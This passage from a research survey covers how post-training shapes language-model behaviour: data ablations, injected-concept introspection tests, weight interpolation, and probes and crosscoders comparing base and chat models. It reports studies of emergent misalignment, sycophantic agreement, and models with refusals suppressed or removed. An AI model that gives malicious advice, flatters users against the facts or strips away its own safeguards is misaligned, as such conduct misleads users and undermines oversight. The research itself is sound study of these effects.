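| SFT data | Safety | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Competition problems (MATH) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
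| Everything | 93.1 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 12.4 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 71.0 | 32.6 | 12.4 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 7.5 |
| Without persona data | 93.9 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 13.5 |
| Without mathematics data | 93.5 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 12.0 |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and hardly affected the other scores. The model still scored 74.7 on safety, probably because the base model already refused some requests and because the tests also give credit for answering harmless ones. The remaining datasets may also contain refusals.

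WildChat is a plausible source of refusals, because GPT-4 presumably declined some of the requests in it. The safety score rose slightly when Ai2 removed WildChat, but this doesn't rule it out, because the safety data remained and could have produced the same refusals. When two datasets produce the same behaviour, removing either one may have no effect, even if removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

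Deleting data also shortens the training. Mathematics makes up 36 per cent of Tülu 3's SFT prompts, so the model without it had about a third less training overall. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers selected 1,600 of 64,000 examples from the version of the Tülu 3 data used for OLMo 2. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight in the loss, replaced their responses with refusals, or replaced them with compliant answers. Replacing a response changes what the model is trained to produce without changing the prompt or the number of examples.

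Ablations can also test hypotheses that come from searching the training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where chat models use an ordinary behaviour in the wrong place. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. For Tülu 3, they matched such failures to features of the SFT prompts, such as a phrasing that often precedes a correction. These matches are only correlations, so the team tested them with data ablations.

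Developers run these tests for their own purposes. According to the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), Meta left out each of seven groups of instruction data in turn while training a small model. Performance dropped most without the Tülu 3 data or a collection of science questions, and Meta adjusted the data mixture based on these results.

### Detecting an injected concept

One series of ablations went beyond the choice of data to test which feature of the training itself produces a behaviour. The behaviour comes from a task that Lindsey devised at Anthropic to test whether a model can report on its own internal state (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

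As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a pattern for the concept "bread", a researcher records the activations at one layer when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for other words. This gives a vector v. The researcher then starts a new conversation, explains that a "thought" may be injected into the model, and asks whether the model detects one. In injection trials, the researcher changes the activations h at that layer to

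h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. In control trials, the activations stay as they are.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports noticing something, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials in which it does so. In signal detection theory, these are the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart will have similar rates for both. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, with no false positives in 100 control trials.

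The base models that Lindsey tested often reported injections that had not happened, and none performed better than chance. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to drawing out the ability, but notes that it is unclear whether differences between the finished Claude models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) studied the same task in open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, the base model answered yes in about 40 per cent of injection trials and 42.3 per cent of control trials. At the standard strength of 4, the chat model answered yes in 38 per cent of injection trials and none of the control trials. Post-training therefore hardly changed how often Gemma reported a real injection, but it eliminated the false reports. A study without control trials would have found no effect of post-training.

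The base model received plain text, while the chat model received its usual template. This difference in format cannot explain the result, because the chat model still detected some injections and had no false positives when it received plain text.

Macar and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find the stage responsible. The base and SFT checkpoints had many false positives and could not distinguish the trials. The DPO checkpoint was the first that could, and its false positive rate was close to zero.

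DPO differs from SFT in its data and its loss. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs, randomly chosen from Ai2's public DPO data. They made one pass through the pairs and trained only a small set of added weights. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Training after SFT | Detection minus false positives (points) |
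|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

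Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability. Keeping the model close to its starting point, as the drift penalty does, is not enough either. Shuffling the pairs kept all the text and the DPO loss but made the preferences random, and the model performed at about chance. The successful runs all had a consistent comparison between a better answer and a worse one.

A negative score means the model said yes less often with an injection than without one. This probably happens because strong injections can garble an answer, and the judge counts garbled answers as "no". The shuffled run scored 12 points higher than the SFT checkpoint, but this is not evidence of any ability, since a model that always says no also scores zero.

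The base model scored +8.4 when the researchers applied DPO to it directly, so SFT was not a necessary first step. They also tested whether the ability depended on a particular kind of preference data by leaving out one domain at a time and by training on each domain alone.

| Domain | All the other domains | This domain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +11.5 | +3.8 |
| Language-processing tasks | +11.1 | +6.5 |
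| Instruction following | +11.6 | +10.5 |
| General | +13.1 | +11.9 |
| Code | +14.2 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics | +12.7 | +7.8 |
| Science | +11.9 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual | +8.3 | +14.9 |

No single domain was necessary, and training on single domains shows that they can replace one another. Without that second test, someone might have concluded that the preference data hardly mattered. Macar and colleagues call every domain sufficient, which slightly overstates the result for safety, whose +3.8 has an uncertainty of 2.7 points. Multilingual data alone worked as well as the full mixture, so the model evidently did not need examples about injected thoughts, and searching the preference data for them would probably not have revealed the cause. They don't know why learning from comparisons has this effect.

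The result also depended on DPO's β setting, where higher values hold the model closer to its starting point. The score was +14.4 with β at 0.1 but −0.3 with β at 0.5. A team that tried only the higher value would have reported that DPO does not produce the ability.

For Gemma, most of the effect remains unexplained. Macar and colleagues applied DPO with the OLMo data to Gemma's base model, and the best of three settings raised its score from −2.7 to +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model. The researchers suspect that Google used further stages or data that they could not reproduce. A known procedure can therefore produce a weak version of the behaviour in Gemma, but Google's model may have acquired it in another way.

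There is also some doubt about what the task measures. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models frequently misclassified these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that at many layers, an injection made models answer yes to a third-person version of the question about as often as to the first-person one. So the ability that appears at DPO may be a general sensitivity to something unusual. The ablations still show which training produces it, but they do not justify calling it introspection in a strong sense.

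### Suppressing refusals in a finished model

Chat models often deny having thoughts or internal states, which could hide an ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma's chat model by suppressing a pattern of internal activity that its refusals depend on. The test required no retraining and no knowledge of Google's training data.

They used an injection strength of 2 because the altered model became less coherent at higher strengths. The detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent.

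A researcher who tested only the ordinary chat model would have found that Gemma missed nine out of ten injections at this strength. This would have described the released model accurately but been a poor guide to what the network could do. The same problem affects any null result based on a chat model's denials, for example about being shut down. One way to check such a result would be to suppress refusals.

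*Latent Introspection* (2026) had left the cause of such denials open. In that study, signs of detection appeared in a model's middle layers and faded sharply before the output. The researchers suggested that post-training might penalise unusual claims about oneself, that such claims might be improbable in pretraining text, or that the question might be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. The Gemma result favours the post-training explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the pattern that Macar and colleagues suppressed may have come partly from pretraining.

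An altered network may also behave differently because the alteration damaged it. Suppressing refusals raised Gemma's false positive rate by 7 points, much less than would be expected if it had merely made the model more inclined to say yes. Macar and colleagues also tried an equally large change in a random direction, which did not improve discrimination in most settings. They repeated the comparison in four other models and found some improvement in each, but the size varied widely. At the best combination of layer and strength, discrimination rose by 58.2 points in Gemma and 14.6 in OLMo 3.1. OLMo's average gain at strength 2 was negligible.

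The researchers also further trained five chat models with DPO to counteract the denials, using about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. Detection improved in four of the five models at strength 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Training on emotional language produced many false positives, and training on cautious language had no effect. These comparisons make it more likely that the denials themselves were suppressing detection, because other changes in style did not produce the same improvement.

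In another test, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector on 400 concepts to improve performance on the detection task. When they added it to Gemma's activations, detection of 100 other concepts rose by about 75 points, still without false positives. They take this as evidence that the model already had the ability. But training on the task can also teach it, as Singh and colleagues point out in explaining why they left fine-tuned models out of their own study.

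### Versions that only the developer can train

Suppressing refusals after training substitutes for a cleaner experiment, in which the developer trains the same model without teaching it to refuse. OpenAI has such a version of GPT-4o for internal use. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used it to study why a model trained to give bad answers on one subject may start to behave badly on others.

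Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, covering subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and used a grading model to check the responses for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

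Safety training neither caused nor prevented this effect under supervised fine-tuning, since the version without refusal training became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training could have mattered in either direction. A model that had learned to behave well might have resisted the change, or it might have learned a sharp distinction between good and bad assistants that made it easier to switch from one to the other.

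The two versions did differ under reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, this time rewarding incorrect answers, and the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. The effect of leaving out safety training therefore depends on the kind of training that follows.

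The version of GPT-4o without refusal training differs from the ordinary model in more than one way. OpenAI removed the refusals from its training data and then also rewarded it for answering every request. Before any fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it already scored 7 per cent for misalignment, partly because it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Wang and colleagues believe this was a side effect of how OpenAI trained it. Lindsey's equivalent versions of Claude have the same limitation, because their post-training put less emphasis on honesty as well as on refusing. Some of them took part in the injection task more readily than the released models, but others had many false positives.

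OpenAI came closer to changing only one part in a test of a new safety method. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They kept the architecture, the pretraining data, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training the same. One version learned when to refuse. The other learned to give as much help as the safety rules allow, with the reward

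r = h · s,

where h measures helpfulness and s compliance with the rules, both from 0 to 1. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the second version gave safer answers. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained with the new method. The results were broadly similar, but this comparison is less informative because the models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. It is the only one of the two that outsiders can run. They can't repeat the GPT-4o experiment because OpenAI has released neither version's weights, though they could try something similar by training a model on an open recipe with and without its safety data.

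### Turning post-training down

If a developer has released both the base and chat weights, anyone can create models in between. The method, called partial adaptation, requires no training:

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_chat − W_base).

This gives the base model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. Intermediate values apply a fraction of the change that post-training made to each weight. A behaviour that comes from post-training should usually become stronger as λ increases.

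İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, used the method in place of training checkpoints, which developers rarely release. They tested 18 pairs of base and chat models at nine values of λ. Their main benchmark had 21 language tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. They also used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how well the models answered open-ended requests. The table shows five of the pairs, and its last column compares the best mixture with the full chat model.

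| Model | Base | Chat | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Change in AlpacaEval win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 0.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |

The full chat model was never the best on the 21 tasks. In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture beat both the base and chat models, though by at most 2.5 points over the better of the two. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model did best. The mixtures that did best on the tasks were worse than the chat models at answering open-ended requests, although some larger models lost very little.

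On these tasks, the base and chat versions of OLMo 2 7B score only 0.3 points apart, but the model halfway between them scores more than 2 points higher than either. Post-training may have both helpful and harmful effects on such tasks, which nearly cancel in the chat model. Comparing only the base and chat models would suggest that post-training has almost no effect.

Another explanation is that averaging two sets of weights can improve a model by itself. For example, Ai2 released an average of two training runs as an Olmo 3 checkpoint. Choosing the best of nine values of λ on the same benchmark also makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. The mixture at λ = 0.5 is not a model from halfway through post-training, although İrsoy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the mixtures may resemble the real course of training. They leave a thorough comparison to future research.

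A dose test also needs a control, since any change to a network's weights can alter its behaviour. *Imprinting* (2026) used random weight changes as its control. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on responses from different teachers, one that avoided harm and one that accepted it. They then moved the weights of the harm-avoiding copy step by step towards those of the other. The rate of harmful behaviour increased with each dose in both model families tested, Granite and Qwen, but the random changes produced no comparable increase.

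The two copies in that experiment differed only in their teacher, so the dose corresponded to one known difference. With a released base model and its chat version, λ scales all of post-training at once. Partial adaptation can therefore support the claim that a behaviour depends on post-training, but it cannot identify which part is responsible.

### Adding a safety stage of one's own

When researchers cannot remove a developer's safety training, they can add a stage of safety training themselves and measure what happens to that stage's effects. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, adopted this design after a simpler one failed. He had planned to train four open-weight chat models to be more helpful as agents and measure how much of their developers' safety training was lost.

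He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, which scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. All four models had been through safety training, but with one of the two judge models they averaged only between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety, so they had little safe behaviour to lose.

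Plaut therefore trained the models for safety himself with DPO, and then for helpfulness. He measured how much of the gain survived as

persistence = [S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)],

where S is the safety score. Suppose a model scores 1.4 after helpfulness training alone, 2.4 after safety training alone, and 2.2 after both. The persistence is then 0.8 / 1.0, or 80 per cent. Plaut did not use the original chat model as the baseline because its score reflects its developer's decisions.

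On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain persisted, with a range of 64 to 105 per cent across individual models and settings. When Plaut reversed the order, an average of only 11 per cent of the helpfulness gain survived the later safety training with one setting of β, and 4 per cent with the other. The safety stage thus had the larger influence in both orders.

The added stage is documented, but the models had already been through their developers' undocumented training, which may affect how they respond to the new stage. A cleaner experiment would start from base models and use an open recipe for the earlier stages too. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case the safety gains would have persisted because the training had barely changed the models.

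Plaut's result need not conflict with that of Fraser and colleagues, whose models fulfilled more unsafe requests after training on harmless data. Fraser's team measured responses to requests that a model should refuse, while most of Plaut's tasks call for checking a detail or asking a question before acting. His 84 per cent describes how well his own safety stage lasted in that setting, not how well the developers' refusal training would last.

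## Comparing the internals of base and chat models

Suppose a chat model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion more often than its base model does. Post-training may have created a mechanism for agreeing, strengthened one the base model already had, or changed how existing information reaches the answer. Each of these would produce the same rise in wrong answers, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting wrong answers. Researchers who have both sets of weights can look for the difference inside the networks, even if the developer has published nothing about the training.

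### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They trained a base model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in a consistent style, and the resulting model followed instructions well.

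If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, hidden post-training is a serious confound for studies of how a chat model answers, but a minor one for studies of what it knows. The implications for refusals or a habit of agreeing are less clear, because these are neither knowledge nor mere format. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), the early evidence came mainly from chat, where a change of style makes a large difference. That left open whether post-training improves reasoning or can add new knowledge.

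Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on vague terms and offer a definition that researchers can measure. Let

C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the weights θ.

The program can contain training data, extra weights or a prompt. The hypothesis says that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from SmolLM3 or Olmo 3. Reaching the best performance with a pretrained checkpoint typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained checkpoints reached the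 same level with far shorter programs.

This supports the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But the length of a program does not show where in the network it acts or how much its effects matter. A program of a few kilobytes, for example, could be enough to make a model refuse medical questions.

### Reading and exchanging activations

If the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave the model's representation of a text largely intact and change how the model turns that representation into an answer.

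In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model produces its answer from the activations at the last token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, though the model may not use it.

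Activation patching tests what affects the answer. The researcher runs the same prompt through two models, copies the activations at chosen tokens in one layer from the first model into the second, and lets the second model finish. The result is often given as

share transferred = [Y(patched) − Y(recipient)] / [Y(donor) − Y(recipient)],

where Y is the measured behaviour. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Both methods can work on a base model and its chat version without any conversion, because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

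### Judging whether AI wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, published in November 2026, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam used probes on six base models and their post-trained versions, and stitching and patching on some of them. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families and had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their task was to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The models are unlikely to have memorised the human chat messages, which the students who wrote them had never published, or the human newspaper articles, which were not available in digital form as far as Laubrock knew. The human summaries came from published textbooks.

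Many models gave the same answer to nearly every text. Laubrock therefore measured how strongly a model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" for each text, and computed d′ from how well these preferences separated human texts from AI texts. A negative d′ means that the model preferred "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A bias towards one answer cannot cause this, because it shifts the preference for all texts alike.

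Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so telling the texts apart did not require a language model. The models' own answers reflected little of this information. Many were close to chance, and the post-trained Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

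The post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons when both received the same plain prompt. The average change across the model families was −0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The average was −0.29 when two more versions of the prompt were included. Individual results were less stable, and d′ fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved most models' answers, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five pairs tested this way.

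Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them that AI had written either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts. For an ideal judge, this difference would raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models moved by 6 to 51 per cent of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. Part of this increase reflects more extreme preferences in general.

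For OLMo 2 and Apertus, checkpoints from different training stages showed that the fall on the textbook summaries happened during SFT. The table shows the results of Laubrock's swapping parts between the base and SFT versions of Apertus, which has 32 layers.

| Version of Apertus | d′ on textbook summaries |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 |
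| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 |
| SFT, with base activations for the text at layer 16 | −0.11 |
| SFT, with base activations after the text at layer 16 | 0.41 |

The first eight layers determined the result, whereas the upper layers should have done so if SFT had changed only the final wording of the answer. By the middle of the network, the difference was in the activations for the question and answer cue that follow the text, and exchanging the activations for the text itself had almost no effect. OLMo 2 gave the same result at layer 16. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the activations for the text carried part of the difference, so SFT had also changed how Apertus represented the text.

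The stitched models are imperfect evidence, because both scored outside the range of the two originals. This hardly happened in a control test on true and false facts, but the models answered those questions well above chance, and small disturbances can reorder answers much more easily when a model is close to guessing. On the chat messages, the first eight SFT layers also did not reproduce the effect of SFT.

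### Repairing answers about negated statements

Post-training does not always make a judgement worse. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The test could register a d′ of at most 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
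| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The information was available in every base model, but four of them used it poorly or not at all. A behavioural test alone would suggest that post-training had taught these four models to understand negation. The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence, because they put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False". The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already used the information well, which Laubrock attributes to instruction-like text in their pretraining data.

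A probe trained on simple statements without negation helps explain the errors. When Laubrock applied it to the negated statements, it classified them the wrong way round in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. It seems to have detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe classified the negated statements the right way round in both models.

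SFT produced this improvement differently in the two models. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, so SFT had changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, copying the activations for the statement transferred at most 23 per cent at any layer, while copying the activations after the statement into layer 10 transferred 96 per cent. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore describes Apertus fairly well here, but describes OLMo 2 rather badly.

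### What 2,000 labelled examples changed

The training data may explain why one judgement got worse and the other better. Laubrock searched the Tülu 3 SFT data used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and the search may have missed some requests.

To test the idea, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 Tülu 3 conversations. In some runs he added 1,994 judgements about who had written German news articles, with either correct or random labels. He ran each version with three seeds. The table gives the d′ of the answers, with Ai2's own SFT checkpoint for comparison.

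| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Random labels | Ai2's SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Correct labels greatly improved answers about newspaper segments and summaries, but made answers about chat messages worse than chance. Some features that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats. A word-frequency classifier trained on the news articles made the same kind of mistake.

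The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to use a signal that the base model already represented. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's activations for the news articles and applied it to the chat messages. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Probes could detect the true authorship of the chat messages as well as before, even though the answers now tended to be wrong.

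A couple of thousand training examples can reverse a chat model's judgement on texts that look nothing like them, and a researcher without access to the training data would see only that the model is oddly bad at the task. However, these examples made up about 9 per cent of the training examples in these runs. They would make up 0.2 per cent of the full Tülu 3 data and might have less influence there.

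The experiment also did not explain the original fall in d′. Ai2's SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and summaries, but the runs without added judgements stayed close to the base model. Those runs used about 2 per cent of Ai2's conversations and trained only a small set of added weights, and either difference could explain why d′ did not fall.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

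The authorship study concerns how a model uses information. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components behind a familiar fault of chat models. They chose multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer as an opinion. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Each head's effect is

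(Δ patched − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion),

where Δ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the user's. An effect of 1 means that changing this one head fully restores the original preference, and 0 means that it does nothing.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention heads in layers 17 and above retrieved the answer, whether or not the user had given an opinion. Some heads in earlier layers carried the user's opinion, which influenced the retrieval. Replacing the output of the four strongest opinion heads cut the share of answers that followed the user's opinion from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

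Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in the base and chat models. For the later heads, the slope of chat-model effects plotted against base-model effects was 1.01, so post-training had left answer retrieval almost unchanged. The slope for the earlier heads was 1.33. The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

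Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The doubling probably overstates the general change, because choosing the strongest heads in the chat model favours those that became stronger. The slope of 1.33 is a more conservative estimate because it covers all the early heads.

The prompts also differed. Both models saw the wrong answer as the bare statement "The answer is" followed by its letter, but only the chat model received a chat template. Prompts alone can change how strongly heads respond. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that instructions and worked examples activated 73 per cent of the same task-related heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These heads were more active for prompts that the model answered correctly. If the template affected heads generally, the retrieval heads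 should have changed too, but they hardly did. However, the template also marks the statement as coming from a user, which might affect the opinion heads in particular. Running the chat model without its template would test this.

The comparison cannot show which part of Meta's post-training strengthened the heads. Olmo 3 would be a good model for studying which stage strengthens such heads, since its rate of wrong agreement more than doubled at DPO and its checkpoints are public.

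Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe another mechanism that was already present before post-training. They studied how four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether a statement is true. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Other components, which they call counterweights, pushed against it. As the researchers weakened the signal from the main neurons, the counterweights pushed less and eventually began to support the right verdict. Over the normal range, each component's contribution followed a straight line,

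E = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. The base models responded in the same way, so post-training did not create the counterweights.

Counterweights also complicate ablations. When a researcher removes a main neuron, the counterweights stop opposing the verdict, so the model performs better than it would have if their activity had stayed the same. This makes the neuron look less important than it was.

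### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

Studies of heads and probes begin with a behaviour that the researcher has chosen. A crosscoder can look for differences more broadly. It is a separate network that learns one dictionary of features from the activations of both models, so that

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat),

leaving out a constant term. Here fⱼ is how active feature j is on a given text, and the vectors dⱼ are what it contributes to each model's activations. Training keeps most features inactive on any one text, which makes them easier to interpret. If dⱼ(base) has a length of nearly zero while dⱼ(chat) does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

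Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features that appear specific to a chat model often are not. They trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a stricter test of whether they were specific to the chat model.

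The fault lies in how the standard method keeps features inactive. It adds a penalty proportional to

fⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ ),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector. If a feature matters only a little in the base model, shrinking its base vector to zero can save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The dictionary may also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. In either case, a researcher would conclude that post-training had introduced a concept that the base model already had.

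To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations after rescaling. They then trained another crosscoder without this penalty, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to false statements by the user. A third responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?"

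These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. Adding the half that the method ranked as most chat-specific closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions in the first few words of an answer, compared with 6 per cent for the other half.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations on those tokens alone brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. The template tokens sit between the user's request and the answer, so by the middle layer their activations already contain information about the request. Laubrock found the effect of post-training in a similar place using plain prompts without a template.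 The important position may therefore be wherever the prompt calls for an answer, with or without special tokens.

Researchers can use the improved crosscoder to list promising differences, but it still cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that has started to respond to different text, a limitation that Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Their main results also come from one layer of a small model.

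### Inferring safety training from activations

If post-training leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, researchers might be able to detect safety training that a developer has not described. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a version of this idea on 14 models, aiming to find those whose safety training somebody had removed or weakened.

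The test uses 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It takes the average difference between the activations for the harmful and harmless requests as a direction, and measures

separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

along it. Messenger treated a value above 3.5 as a sign of intact safety training and one below 2 as a sign that there was none. He also gave each model 20 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied. The table shows six of the models.

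| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat, refusals removed | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |

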